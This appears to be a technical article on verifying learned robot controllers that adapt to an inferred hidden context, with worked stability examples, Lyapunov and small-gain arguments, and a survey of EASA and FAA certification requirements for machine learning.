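# Verifying learned controllers that adapt to an inferred operating condition

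## Context-conditioned policies and robust controllers

A context-conditioned policy is a controller whose action depends on the current state of a plant (the machine or simulation it controls) and on an estimate of the context, a hidden condition that changes how the plant responds. The context may be a mass, a friction coefficient or the strength of a motor. Engineers usually obtain such policies by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts a neural network by trial and error to earn a high numerical reward. Robust control, which took its modern form in the early 1980s, handles the same uncertainty with one fixed controller, which the engineer proves will work for every plant in a stated set. Anyone verifying a learned controller that adapts will want to know how much of that proof still applies.

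A four-legged robot may have to walk with a load strapped to its back. Its sensors measure its joint angles, its tilt and which feet touch the ground, but not the load. A motor command that lifts a leg briskly when the back is empty lifts it late and low with a 6 kg load, so a robot whose controller is tuned for one case may stumble in the other. The controller can only infer the load from the difference between the movement it commanded and the movement that followed. It must do this within a fraction of a second, because a robot that needed minutes of trial walking to adapt would keep falling during that time.

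### The contextual Markov decision process

Reinforcement learning describes a control task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, the probability of each next state after an action, a reward, and a distribution of starting states. *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) adds a hidden parameter called the context. It defines a contextual Markov decision process as a tuple (C, S, A, M(c)), where C is the set of contexts and M maps each context c to a Markov decision process with the same states and actions but its own transition probabilities, rewards and starting distribution. The environment picks a context at the start of each episode, at random or even adversarially, and keeps it to the end without revealing it.

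Including the context in the state would give a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model for hidden information. Hallak and colleagues avoided this for two reasons. The context stays constant within an episode, so simpler methods may be enough, and POMDPs usually assume a probability distribution over contexts, an assumption they did not want to make. The second reason matters more for verification, because a guarantee of safety for every payload up to 6 kg needs no distribution, while a guarantee for 99% of payloads does. Their model also differs from the usual robust Markov decision process, where an adversary may choose the transition probabilities separately for each state and action. In their model, these probabilities are linked because a single payload determines all of them. A verifier who ignores this link still gets a valid guarantee, but has to guard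 against combinations that no payload produces.

Later work, such as *Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Discrete Markovian Context Evolution* (2022), treats contexts that change at random during an episode. Biedenkapp (2026), in *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes contexts that the environment imposes, such as a payload, from those that the controller's own behaviour changes, such as battery charge or actuator wear. A training range therefore has to specify how fast the context can change as well as the values it can take.

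Biedenkapp also distinguishes a context-oblivious policy, which maps the state to an action, from a context-aware policy, which maps the state and the context to an action. His toy example shows why the difference can matter. The action and the context are each 0 or 1, and the reward is 1 when they differ. If both contexts are equally likely, no context-oblivious policy does better than choosing actions at random.

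### Teacher-student training

A simulator can supply the true context, but it is unavailable in the real world, so teacher-student training uses the true context during training and an estimate afterwards. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) trained an influential version, Rapid Motor Adaptation (*RMA*), in simulation and ran it on Unitree's A1, a 12 kg four-legged robot.

In the first phase, the simulator supplies a vector e of 17 true values: the mass and its position, the strength of each of the 12 motors, the ground friction and the local terrain height. A small network, the privileged encoder μ, compresses e into a vector z of eight numbers. The policy π takes z, the 30 numbers of the robot's state and the previous action, and outputs target angles for the 12 joints. Reinforcement learning trains μ and π together, so z comes to encode the information about the conditions that helps the robot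 walk. This phase took 1.2 billion simulated steps, about a day on a desktop machine.

The second phase trains another network φ, the adaptation module, to reproduce μ's output z without access to e. Its input is the last 50 states and actions, half a second of experience, and training minimizes the squared error ‖ẑ − z‖², where ẑ is φ's estimate. φ is the encoder proper, since it infers the context from recent history. To collect training data, Kumar and colleagues let the policy act on φ's own estimates, which were random at first, and paired the resulting histories, stumbles included, with the true z. They repeated the process until the error stopped falling. If the policy had acted on the true z, the data would have contained only smooth walking.

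After that, the weights stay fixed. On the robot, φ recomputes ẑ about ten times a second, and π uses the latest ẑ to choose an action a hundred times a second. The policy adapts only through changes in the eight numbers that make up ẑ.

During training, the payload ranged from 0 to 6 kg, friction from 0.05 to 4.5, and motor strength from 90% to 110% of nominal. These conditions were resampled with probability 0.004 at each step, or once every 2.5 seconds on average. In simulated tests over slightly wider ranges, the adaptive controller succeeded in 73.5% of episodes, compared with 76.2% for the teacher, which had the true z, and 62.4% for a policy trained on the same variations without any context. Using an estimate of z instead of the true value therefore lowered the success rate only slightly, and adapting to context raised it by eleven percentage points. More than a quarter of the adaptive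 controller's episodes still failed, and because these rates are averages over sampled episodes, they don't support claims about any particular payload.

The inferred context, ẑ, has no physical units. Kumar and colleagues left it this way because ẑ need not be correct, as long as it leads to the right action. A variant that estimated the 17 physical values directly succeeded in only 56.5% of episodes. The lack of units makes verification harder, because no one can check ẑ against a physical measurement.

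Sometimes the student falls well short of the teacher. In *Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots*, Kumar, Li and colleagues (2022) could not get the error of φ low enough on the two-legged robot Cassie, even with about two seconds of history. They froze φ and retrained the policy on the imperfect estimates. This improved the walking, but a proof that the teacher is stable with the true context does not cover the retrained policy, because its weights have changed.

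*PACE* (2026) and *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) merge the phases, training teacher and student in a single stage. *RAIWAY* (2026) describes an earlier method, Regularized Online Adaptation, that also keeps the teacher's z predictable from the robot's own history. This addresses a problem that *TAME-Nav* (2026) notes: a teacher that relies too heavily on privileged information can learn behaviour that the student cannot imitate. *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026) outlines another approach, which gives the privileged information only to the critic, the network that scores actions during training. *SleepWalking* (2026) drops the separate context vector and uses a recurrent network, which has an internal memory, to map history directly to action. All these methods produce a fixed function from recent history to action, which runs without any teacher once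 deployed and is what someone has to verify.

### Randomized training and classical adaptive control

Randomizing the simulator and inferring a context are separate choices. Rapid Motor Adaptation does both. Domain randomization in the usual sense does only the first. Training draws masses, geometries or scaling factors anew for each episode and fits one policy that never receives them. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization*, write the aim as choosing the controller K that minimizes

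E[ J(K, θ) ], with θ drawn from a distribution p,

where θ stands for the plant's parameters and J for the long-run cost. Worst-case robust control replaces the average by the largest value of J. With a bounded reward, a few contexts in which the robot always falls barely move an average, so good training results are compatible with certain failure at some payloads. The method has a relative in robust control itself, the scenario approach. As *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* (2026) explains, that approach draws its sample of plants once at the outset, whereas domain randomization keeps drawing.

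Whether domain randomization or robust control works better depends on how much data is available. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares them for linear plants with quadratic costs and parameters estimated from data. With a well-chosen sampling distribution, domain randomization approaches the optimal cost at the best possible rate as data accumulate. With little data, robust control does better because it can stabilize a plant even when the parameter estimates are coarse.

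The benefit of an explicit context depends on the metric. In *In-Hand Object Rotation via Rapid Motor Adaptation*, Qi, Kumar and colleagues (2022) trained a robot hand to turn objects with its fingertips. Within the training distribution, adaptation increased speed but hardly improved safety. The adaptive policy earned a rotation reward of 222 and held the object for 0.82 of the maximum time, compared with 176 and 0.81 for the domain-randomized policy. Memory makes the distinction between context-conditioned and robust controllers less clear, because a recurrent network can adapt without a separate encoder. In *A-NC*, Paluch, Bolli and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent networks on data from a model-based controller for a cart that balances a pole. The networks adjusted to pole lengths that the robot could not measure and outperformed memoryless networks trained by domain randomization.

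Classical adaptive control also estimates the plant while it runs, but an engineer designs the estimator. A plant small enough for hand calculation shows the difference:

x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) + b u(t).

The state x should go to zero. Left alone it grows by 20% per step. The controller chooses u, and the unknown b is the context, the strength with which the actuator moves the plant (a heavier load would mean a smaller b). An adaptive controller with a current estimate b̂ predicts the next state, observes the error and corrects itself:

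b̂(t+1) = b̂(t) + γ u(t) [x(t+1) − 1.2 x(t) − b̂(t) u(t)] / (1 + u(t)²).

The bracket equals (b − b̂(t)) u(t), so each step multiplies the estimation error b − b̂ by 1 − γ u²/(1 + u²). For any γ between 0 and 2, this factor has absolute value at most one, so the error never grows if b is constant and there is no noise. The designer chose the law so that this could be proved. Training an encoder to minimize ‖ẑ − z‖² makes its average error small on the training histories, but doesn't guarantee that the error never grows.

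### What a robust certificate states

A robust certificate is a proof that a property holds for one controller with every plant in a given set. The property may be stability alone, which LibreTexts' *Robust stability in SISO systems* calls robust stability, or stability with acceptable performance, which it calls robust performance. In *Feedback Control Theory*, Doyle, Francis and Tannenbaum (1990) write the plant as y = (P + Δ)u + n, where P is a nominal model, Δ is an unknown perturbation and n is an unknown disturbance. They assume only that Δ and n belong to given sets, and assign no probabilities to them.

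The set of plants that a robust controller is designed to handle is a modelling choice, and it can be too large. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, one common description of uncertainty admits models of arbitrarily large order, so it greatly overestimates the set of relevant plants when only the values of a few parameters are uncertain. A controller that must work for all of them will be conservative. The proof also applies to models rather than to the physical machine. Doyle and colleagues held that going from a model to a working machine always takes a "leap of faith", which good modelling makes more manageable but does not remove. Both limitations also apply to controllers that adapt.

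The simplest controller for the small plant is a fixed gain, u = −k x, which gives x(t+1) = (1.2 − bk) x(t). Then x goes to zero exactly when |1.2 − bk| < 1, or 0.2 < bk < 2.2. For this to hold for every b from b_min to b_max, k must be between 0.2/b_min and 2.2/b_max, which is possible only if b_max is less than 11 times b_min. This is a small case of the gain margin problem. *Non-Euclidian Metrics and the Robust Stabilization of Systems with Parameter Uncertainty* (Khargonekar and Tannenbaum, 1985) treats this and other robust design problems in general form.

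For b from 0.2 to 2, the ratio is 10 and k = 1.05 can be certified, but only with a small margin, since the state shrinks by just 1% per step at b = 0.2. For b from 0.2 to 4, the ratio is 20 and no fixed gain works for the whole range, because b = 0.2 requires k above 1 and b = 4 requires k below 0.55.

### Lyapunov functions and small gain

For most plants, stability cannot be read off a single number. The general tool is a Lyapunov function, a function V of the state that is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and falls along every trajectory. If V(x(t+1)) ≤ ρ V(x(t)) for some ρ below one, then V shrinks to zero and the state converges to the target, which can be shown without computing a trajectory. For the fixed gain, V = x² gives V(x(t+1)) = (1.2 − bk)² V(x(t)), which leads to the same condition as before, but the same V works for every b. With k = 1.05, x² falls at each step for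 any context b between 0.2 and 2, so the certificate holds even if b keeps changing. In plants with several state variables, each context may have its own Lyapunov function while no single function works for all of them.

Because real actuators have limits, a proof may cover only some starting states. Suppose |u| cannot exceed 1. From any x above 5b, even full control effort leaves 1.2x − b, which is larger than x, so the state diverges. The region of attraction, the set of starting states from which the system is sure to return, can therefore be no larger than |x| < 5b. This limit is |x| < 20 for b = 4 and |x| < 1 for b = 0.2. A proof for all contexts in between can cover at most the smaller region, |x| < 1.

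The small-gain theorem treats the uncertainty as a second system in a loop with the first. Each system has a gain, the largest ratio of the size of its output to the size of its input. If the product of the two gains is below one, a disturbance shrinks on every trip round the loop and the loop is stable. To apply this, pick a nominal value b₀ and split the plant in two:

x(t+1) = (1.2 − b₀k) x(t) + w(t), with w(t) = −(b − b₀) k x(t).

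The first part turns w into x with gain 1/(1 − |1.2 − b₀k|), and the second turns x into w with gain |b − b₀| k. The theorem requires |b − b₀| k < 1 − |1.2 − b₀k|. With k = 1.2/b₀ this gives 0.2 < bk < 2.2, which is the exact stability range. With k = 1/b₀ it gives 0.2 < bk < 1.8, which excludes some plants that the controller does stabilize. The condition is sufficient but often stricter than necessary. It is useful because it requires only the gain of the unknown block, which can be a neural network.

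*Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly bounds a learned controller. A model-based controller provides stability, and a network trained by domain randomization adds a correction. The Lyapunov analysis assumes nothing about the network except the level at which its output saturates. On the small plant, u = −k x + v with |v| ≤ v̄ eventually brings |x| down to b v̄ / (1 − |1.2 − bk|) or arbitrarily close to it, however v is computed and whether or not the network is adaptive. But the argument needs a controller that already stabilizes every plant in the set, and no fixed gain does that for all b from 0.2 to 4.

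### What adaptation buys

A controller that has the true b can use u = −(1.2/b) x, which sends x to zero in one step for every b from 0.2 to 4. This requirement is weaker than the one for a fixed gain, because the controller can choose a suitable k for each b instead of relying on a single k that works for all of them.

The comparison is a little unfair to fixed controllers, because a fixed gain has no memory. Fujinami and colleagues give the plant x(t+1) = a x(t) + u(t), with a equal to 1.1 or −1.1. No fixed gain stabilizes both versions, but u(t) = −0.21 x(t−1) does. In the same way

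u(t) = 0.5 u(t−1) − 0.45 x(t) − 0.09 x(t−1)

stabilizes the running example for every constant b from 0.2 to 4 and estimates nothing. Its closed loop has the characteristic polynomial z² + (0.45b − 1.7) z + 0.6 + 0.09b, whose roots lie inside the unit circle for b between about 0.19 and 4.44. The table gives the factor by which the size of x changes per step, in the long run for the controller with memory.

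| Controller | b = 0.2 | b = 1 | b = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| u = −0.5 x | 1.10 (grows) | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| u = −1.05 x | 0.99 | 0.15 | 3.00 (grows) |
| Fixed controller with memory | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| u = −(1.2/b) x, b known | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At both ends of the range, the controller with memory takes more than thirty steps to halve the state. Adaptation therefore makes control of this plant faster, much as it did for the robot hand, but is not needed for stability. It can matter for stability when the sign of b is unknown. For x(t+1) = x(t) + b u(t) with b equal to 1.1 or −1.1, Fujinami and colleagues note that no linear controller, with or without memory, stabilizes both versions. A controller that applies an input and infers the sign of b from the response can stabilize both.

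The last row of the table assumes that the controller knows the true b. Without noise, b can be computed from recent history as b = (x(t+1) − 1.2 x(t)) / u(t) whenever u(t) is not zero, and an encoder has to learn some approximation to this rule. If the controller uses an estimate b̂ instead of b, the factor per step becomes 1.2 (1 − b/b̂), which is zero only if the estimate is exact. With b̂ = 0.2 and b = 4, the factor is −22.8, far worse than for any fixed gain in the table. The certificate for a fixed gain depends only on the set of plants, but a proof for the adaptive controller must also cover the encoder, including the half second after a load changes, when a window of 50 steps still mixes the old conditions with the new.

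## Stating the claim to be verified

Before proving or testing anything about an adaptive controller, a verifier has to write a claim that could turn out to be false. One example is "With any constant load from 0 to 6 kg, the robot walks ten metres from a standing start without falling", which a single fall would refute. "The robot adapts to its payload" is too vague for any test result to contradict. A full claim has six parts: a model of the plant, a set of contexts, a limit on how fast the context can change, a set of starting states, a property, and a strength (whether the property must hold for all contexts, with a stated probability, or on average).

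### The parts of a claim

The plant model may be an equation or a simulator. Since a proof covers only the model, the claim should include who checked the model against the machine and which measurements they used. A more detailed model is easier to defend as accurate but harder to prove anything about. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a trade-off in safety-critical control between the type of guarantee, the fidelity of the model and the complexity of the task.

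The definition of the set of contexts has to specify which combinations of values can occur. For example, b in the small plant x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) + b u(t) might be a motor's strength s divided by its load m, with s from 0.4 to 2 and m from 0.5 to 2. Then b ranges from 0.2, for the weakest motor with the heaviest load, to 4, and no fixed gain stabilizes the plant over that whole range. But if the operator puts loads above 0.9 only on motors with a strength of at least 0.9, b never falls below 0.44, and u = −0.5 x stabilizes the plant for every permitted combination. The claim that this controller stabilizes the plant in every context therefore has to include the operator's rule as an assumption.

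A claim that a controller works "for every b from 0.2 to 4" is ambiguous unless it also specifies whether b can change during a run, and how fast. The fixed controller with memory from the previous section, u(t) = 0.5 u(t−1) − 0.45 x(t) − 0.09 x(t−1), stabilizes every constant b in that range. But if b alternates between 0.2 and 4 at each step, the state grows by about 27% every two steps. With v(t) = 0.5 u(t−1) − 0.09 x(t−1), each step multiplies the pair (x, v) by the matrix with rows (1.2 − 0.45b, b) and (−0.315, 0.5), and the product of the matrices for b = 4 and b = 0.2 has an eigenvalue of −1.27.

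How fast the context can realistically change depends on its source. Biedenkapp expects contexts imposed by the environment to stay roughly constant and occasionally jump, as friction does when a robot steps off a paved path onto grass. He expects contexts that the controller affects to tend to drift. A claim about a walking robot may need to allow for both jumps and drift.

The starting states include the controller's memory as well as the plant's state. For example, an adaptive controller might apply u = −(1.2/b̂) x and, after each step with nonzero u, recompute b̂ as (x(t+1) − 1.2 x(t)) / u(t). If b is constant and there is no noise, b̂ equals b after one step and x is zero after two. The first step multiplies x by 1.2 (1 − b/b̂(0)), so its effect depends on the initial estimate. Starting from b̂(0) = 4, |x| grows by at most a factor of 1.14 for any b in the range. Starting from b̂(0)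 = 0.2 with b = 4, |x| grows by the factor of 22.8 from the previous section before x returns to zero.

Both versions are stable, but a real machine would probably not survive the second. Stability only concerns where the state ends up, so a safety claim usually has to add limits that the state never crosses. The claim may also require the controller to reach a goal by a deadline. Verifiers often write such requirements in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and timing, so that a program can check each run automatically. A claim can also be about average return, the total reward that reinforcement learning maximizes, but a controller that crosses a limit can still have a high average return if it performs well at other times.

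### All contexts, most contexts, or the average

The two claims below differ only in how they treat b.

| Part | Claim for all b | Claim with a probability |
|---|---|---|
| Plant | x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) + b u(t), no noise, no limit on u | Same |
| Contexts | Every b from 0.2 to 4 | b uniformly random from 0.2 to 4 |
| Rate of change | b constant during a run | Same |
| Starting states | Every x(0) from −1 to 1, with the controller's memory at a stated initial value | Same |
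| Property | x always stays between −2 and 2, and is between −0.1 and 0.1 at step 50 | Same |
| Strength | No exceptions | True for at least 90% of draws of b |

The claim for all b needs a proof, because there are infinitely many values to cover. For the adaptive controller with b̂(0) = 4, the calculation above proves the claim by showing that |x| never exceeds 1.14 and that x is zero from step two onwards. Testing a finite set of values cannot establish such a claim without a separate argument that limits how much the outcome can change between them. A single run can refute it, as happens for the fixed controller with memory, which leaves x at 0.46 after 50 steps when b = 0.2 and x(0) = 1.

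Checking the probabilistic claim requires drawing independent values of b from the stated distribution, running the controller once for each, and counting the failures. It also requires a confidence level, because a sample can contain unusually few failures by chance, and a reason to believe that contexts in deployment will follow the same distribution. A later section covers how many runs are enough. The controller u = −0.5x can be checked without sampling, because the state shrinks from 1 to 0.1 or less within 50 steps exactly when |1.2 − 0.5b|⁵⁰ ≤ 0.1. This holds for b from about 0.49 to 4, or 92.4% of the range. The probabilistic claim is therefore true for this controller, but the claim for all b is false, since at b = 0.2 the state grows to 117 times its initial size after 50 steps.

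With a reward of 1 for each successful run and 0 for each failure, u = −0.5 x has an average return of 0.92. All its failures occur when a weak motor carries a heavy load. If such combinations made up one training run in a thousand, the average return would be 0.999, but the controller would still fail for every one of them. Because b stays constant during a run and may stay constant for the life of a machine, a failure rate of 7.6% may mean that 7.6% of the machines never work.

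An average implies a weak probabilistic claim. If every return lies between 0 and 1 and the average is 0.98, at most 4% of runs can have a return of 0.5 or less, because each of those runs falls short of 1 by at least 0.5 and the average shortfall is 0.02. But one cannot tell from the average which contexts those runs come from. Lindemann and colleagues also mention risk metrics, which can describe the tail of the loss distribution. The average loss over the worst 5% of runs, for example, is more sensitive than the overall average to a small set of contexts where the controller performs poorly, but it still depends on how often those contexts appear in the sample.

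Requiring success in every context also has a drawback, since, as Biedenkapp notes, training for the worst case produces very conservative policies that do less well on average. It may therefore make sense to combine requirements of different strength in one claim, for example that the robot must stay upright for all loads and reach its target speed for 95% of them.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

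A controller in deployment may meet the same contexts as in training but in different proportions. This does not affect a claim about all contexts, which does not depend on how often each one occurs, but it can make a probabilistic claim false. For example, if strength and load are each uniformly random over their ranges, rather than b being uniformly random, b still runs from 0.2 to 4, but the failure rate of u = −0.5 x rises from 7.6% to 14.3%, so the 90% claim no longer holds. The standard statistical guarantee presented by Lindemann and colleagues assumes that new data come from the same distribution as the calibration data, or at least are exchangeable with them, meaning that their order carries no information. A verifier can allow for some shift by assuming a limit on its size. If no context becomes more than r times as frequent as in the sample, the failure probability is at most r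 times as large.

A context can also lie outside the range, such as b = 5, which neither claim in the table covers. The adaptive controller happens to work there, since x(1) = −0.3 x(0) and x(2) = 0, but the verifier has to widen the claim and check the proof again before relying on this. For a neural network trained on b from 0.2 to 4, the verifier would have to show success at b = 5 separately.

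The third kind of shift is variation that no value of the context can represent. Suppose a constant push d acts on the plant, so that x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) + b u(t) + d. The adaptive controller then computes b̂ = b + d/u(t), which can be far from b when u is small. Extending the range of b does not help, because the model has no term for d. A claim can cover the push only if its plant model includes d, for instance by allowing any d up to a stated size.

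Robust control has an advantage here, because the broad sets of plants that make its controllers conservative can also include dynamics that nobody thought to model. Statistical claims can cover unmodelled variation too if the runs take place on the physical machine, since the results reflect everything that affected those runs. The claims then apply to later runs under similar conditions, but sampling on hardware is slow and failures can be expensive.

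### What aviation authorities ask for

Aviation regulators are turning several of these parts into requirements. In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning as a basis for future rules. EASA asks applicants to define an operational domain (the conditions under which the whole system should work) and then a more detailed operational design domain for the learned component. If the permitted range of one parameter depends on another, the domain should include that dependence, as with the rule about loads and motors above. The scenarios must also include degraded modes, in which the system does not perform as expected.

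The evidence falls under learning assurance, which EASA defines as planned and systematic actions to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, so that the component meets its requirements and has "sufficient generalisation and robustness capabilities". Developers must show that their data are correct, complete and representative. They also need confidence that the model will perform adequately on unseen operational data and that it is robust in all foreseeable conditions. The first is naturally a statistical claim, while the second is closer to a claim for all contexts. The definition does not specify how strong either claim must be.

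Writing down the domain may be the hardest step. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA's framework gives only limited guidance on defining the two domains and tracing them to the neural network. This step is likely to be harder when the relevant condition is hidden and the controller's estimate of it has no physical units.

EASA also limits how critical the component can be. Development assurance levels in aviation reflect the consequences of failure, with A for the most serious. For supervised learning, EASA will initially accept only components without items at level A or B, and for unsupervised learning only those at level D. This rules out a learned controller whose failure could bring down an airliner. Small uncrewed aircraft may be an easier place to start, because the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) suggests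 that level D may be appropriate for them even when a failure could lead to loss of control.

That suggestion comes from the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, which makes the designer responsible for providing assurance. The developer of a component that stays fixed in service must consider the operating conditions it will meet throughout the product's life. If conditions later move outside that range, the aircraft's continued operational safety programme must address the change. The FAA expects its general performance-based regulations to be adequate for such components. It does not expect the same of its existing software guidance, because nobody can trace thousands of network weights to individual requirements. It proposes new assurance methods and extensive stress testing.

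More detailed rules are being prepared. In November 2025, EASA proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. It plans a second proposal in 2026 to apply them to individual parts of aviation (*EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation*, 2025). SAE International and EUROCAE are jointly writing ED-324/ARP6983, a process standard for machine learning in aircraft. EUROCAE invited comments on a draft in August 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). The two bodies were then aiming to publish in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), while EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gives a target of 31 December 2026. SAE International has already published the committee's taxonomy, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2024), but it is not meant to provide guidance or objectives.

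For a conference of aviation directors in September 2026, EASA (2026) listed questions that authorities might ask an applicant. They include what the boundaries of the intended domain are, what the system should not be used for, whether the evidence covers abnormal and edge cases, and how the operator will detect data drift after deployment. An applicant could answer the first two from a complete claim.

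### Does an inferred context count as learning?

EASA and the FAA both treat systems that learn in operation as a separate case. EASA's Issue 02 covers only models that are "frozen" at the time of approval. The FAA distinguishes learned AI, which is static in operation, from learning AI, which continues to change. It regards assurance for learning AI as a research topic that may require new regulations, active monitoring or recurrent certification.

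A context-conditioned policy has fixed weights, but its response to the same plant state changes with its estimate of the context. The FAA's test is whether an algorithm is under the designer's direct control or "adapts in the operational environment", and such a policy arguably fits both descriptions. FAA (2024) slides describe learned AI as producing deterministic algorithms. This favours classifying the policy as learned, since a fixed network can compute the same action every time from the same history. Neither this wording nor EASA's term "frozen" settles how to treat a changing internal estimate.

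Earlier work on certification defined adaptive systems more broadly. *A Safety-Case Approach for Certifying Adaptive Systems* (Rushby, 2009) defines them as systems that can change their behaviour at runtime, which would include a context-conditioned policy. In *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, Jacklin (2008) at NASA separated gain scheduling, which changes a controller's gains with the operating condition, from "truly adaptive" control, which uses learning algorithms and identifies the plant during operation. He blamed the certification process for keeping truly adaptive control out of commercial use. A context-conditioned policy falls between the two, because its designers fix the response to each estimate in advance, as in gain scheduling, but its encoder has to identify the condition from recent behaviour. Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues, in *Certification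 considerations for adaptive systems*, expected adaptive algorithms to make unmanned aircraft robust to failures and adverse flight conditions, which is also the purpose of inferring a context.

Fixed weights seem the better criterion for the FAA's purposes. The FAA treats learning AI separately because nobody can qualify every version of a system that keeps changing, and a policy with fixed weights has only one version. But the policy's estimate of the context can still cause harm, even if the policy is classified as learned. The evidence has to cover both the range of contexts and the histories that the encoder may receive, including sudden changes of context.

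A more immediate limitation for a controller like Rapid Motor Adaptation is that Issue 02 excludes reinforcement learning, which trained the policy. It does cover supervised learning, which trained the adaptation module. In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 that would add reinforcement learning and more autonomous systems, with comments due by 12 August. Developers who need an answer sooner can ask the authority directly, and EASA recommends early, non-binding technical exchanges for new uses of this kind.

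## Proving stability when the context is known

Stability is easier to prove when the policy always receives the true context θ, because the proof does not have to cover the encoder. Some machines come close to this, such as a rocket whose mass falls as it burns fuel but whose computer can track how much fuel is left. The teacher in Rapid Motor Adaptation also receives the true context, but only in simulation.

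Engineers have long controlled such machines by gain scheduling, in which the controller computes its gains from a measured operating condition. They commonly build a schedule by linearizing the plant at several values of θ, designing a gain for each and interpolating between the gains. For the small plant x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) + b u(t), the rule u = −(1.2/b) x from the first section is a gain schedule. It works even if b changes at every step, as long as the controller reads the current value. For plants with more than one state variable, reading the current value may not be enough to keep the plant stable as the operating condition changes.

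### Why separate checks are not enough

Suppose a scheduled controller gives a plant with two state variables one of these closed loops, depending on the context:

context 1: x(t+1) = [[0.5, 2], [0, 0.5]] x(t)

context 2: x(t+1) = [[0.5, 0], [2, 0.5]] x(t)

Both matrices have a spectral radius (the largest absolute value of an eigenvalue) of 0.5, so the state converges to zero in either context if the context stays constant. A verifier who checked the contexts one at a time would pass both. But if the context alternates at every step, the state can grow without limit. From (1, 4.236), context 1 moves the state to (8.97, 2.12), and context 2 then moves it to (4.49, 19.0), which is 4.49 times the starting state. Each further pair of steps multiplies the state by 4.49 again.

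This happens because the state in each loop grows for a while before it shrinks. Starting from (0, 1) in context 1, the first state variable takes the values 2, 2, 1.5 and 1 before falling further. Context 2 does the same to the second variable. When the context alternates at every step, each loop acts while it is still amplifying the state.

The state converges if each context lasts at least five steps, because the length of the state vector then falls by at least 37% between one change and the next. If the context alternates every four steps, the state can still grow by 0.8% over eight steps. A correct stability claim for this plant therefore has to include a minimum time between changes.

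### Lyapunov functions with and without the context

A common Lyapunov function is a single function V(x) that falls in every context, however quickly the context changes. For example, V = x² is a common Lyapunov function for the small plant with u = −0.5 x and b between 0.44 and 4. The two matrices above have no common Lyapunov function of any shape, because it would have to fall along a path on which the state grows. The approach is therefore conservative, since it cannot certify the two-matrix plant even when the context changes slowly enough to be safe.

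A parameter-dependent Lyapunov function V(x, θ) can have a different shape in each context. For the two matrices, one choice is

V₁(x) = x₁² + 16 x₂² in context 1, and V₂(x) = 16 x₁² + x₂² in context 2.

In its own context, each function falls by at least 34% per step. When the context changes, the proof switches to the other function at the same state, and the value can jump by a factor of up to 16. Seven steps of decrease make up for this jump, because 16 × 0.655⁷ is about 0.82, which is less than 1. The two functions therefore prove convergence if each context lasts at least seven steps. The true threshold is five, so this proof is also conservative, but less so.

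When the context varies continuously, a similar effect appears in the derivative of V. Niloy, Hallmark and colleagues (2026), in *Neural-NPV Control*, consider a plant dx/dt = f(x, u, θ) with a controller u = π(x, θ), where both θ and its rate of change stay within stated limits. The state converges exponentially to zero from nearby starting states if there are positive constants k₁, k₂ and k₃ such that, throughout a region around the target:

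- V(0, θ) = 0 for every θ;
- k₁‖x‖² ≤ V(x, θ) ≤ k₂‖x‖² for every θ;
- dV/dt ≤ −k₃‖x‖² for every θ and every permitted rate of change of θ.

By the chain rule,

dV/dt = (∂V/∂x) · f(x, π(x, θ), θ) + (∂V/∂θ) · dθ/dt.

The first term is the change in V caused by the movement of the state, and the second is the change caused by the context alone. If θ changes fast enough, the second term can outweigh the first and make V rise. For a common Lyapunov function, ∂V/∂θ is zero, so it does not matter how fast θ changes. The third condition is linear in dθ/dt, so it holds for all permitted rates if it holds at the extreme ones. One parameter has two extreme rates to check, and three parameters have eight combinations.

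A proof's limit on how fast θ may change may come from the choice of V rather than from the plant. For dx/dt = −x, the function V = θx² with positive θ has the derivative (dθ/dt − 2θ)x², so it proves convergence only if dθ/dt < 2θ. But θ has no effect on this plant, and V = x² proves convergence however fast θ changes. A failed proof at some rate therefore doesn't show that the plant is unstable at that rate.

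The region of attraction also depends on how the context can change. For the small plant with |u| limited to 1 and b constant, the region given earlier is |x| < 5b, where V(x, b) = (x/5b)² is below 1. If b can later jump to any value from 0.2 to 4, V must be below 1 for all of those values, which leaves |x| < 1. Niloy and colleagues estimate their robust region of attraction the same way, as the set of states where the maximum of V(x, θ) over all θ is at most some level ρ.

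### Training the policy and its Lyapunov function together

Finding V by hand is rarely possible when a neural network controls a nonlinear plant. Niloy and colleagues train one network for the controller and another for V. They knew of no earlier learning-based method for nonlinear plants whose parameters vary.

The Lyapunov function has the form V(x, θ) = xᵀ(φφᵀ + εI)x, where the network outputs the vector φ and ε is a small positive constant. This form satisfies the first two conditions for any network weights. The controller's form keeps its output within the actuator limits and makes the target an equilibrium for every θ. Training therefore only has to satisfy the third condition, that V falls fast enough.

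The controller network first learns to imitate a gain schedule, because training from random weights may not converge. The algorithm then searches for counterexamples by sampling pairs (x, θ) and moving each one in the direction that most increases the violation of the third condition. It adds the resulting points to the training data, and both networks train on them until fewer than 1% of new samples violate the condition. A second stage repeats the search inside the estimated region of attraction and adds a term to the training objective that favors a larger region.

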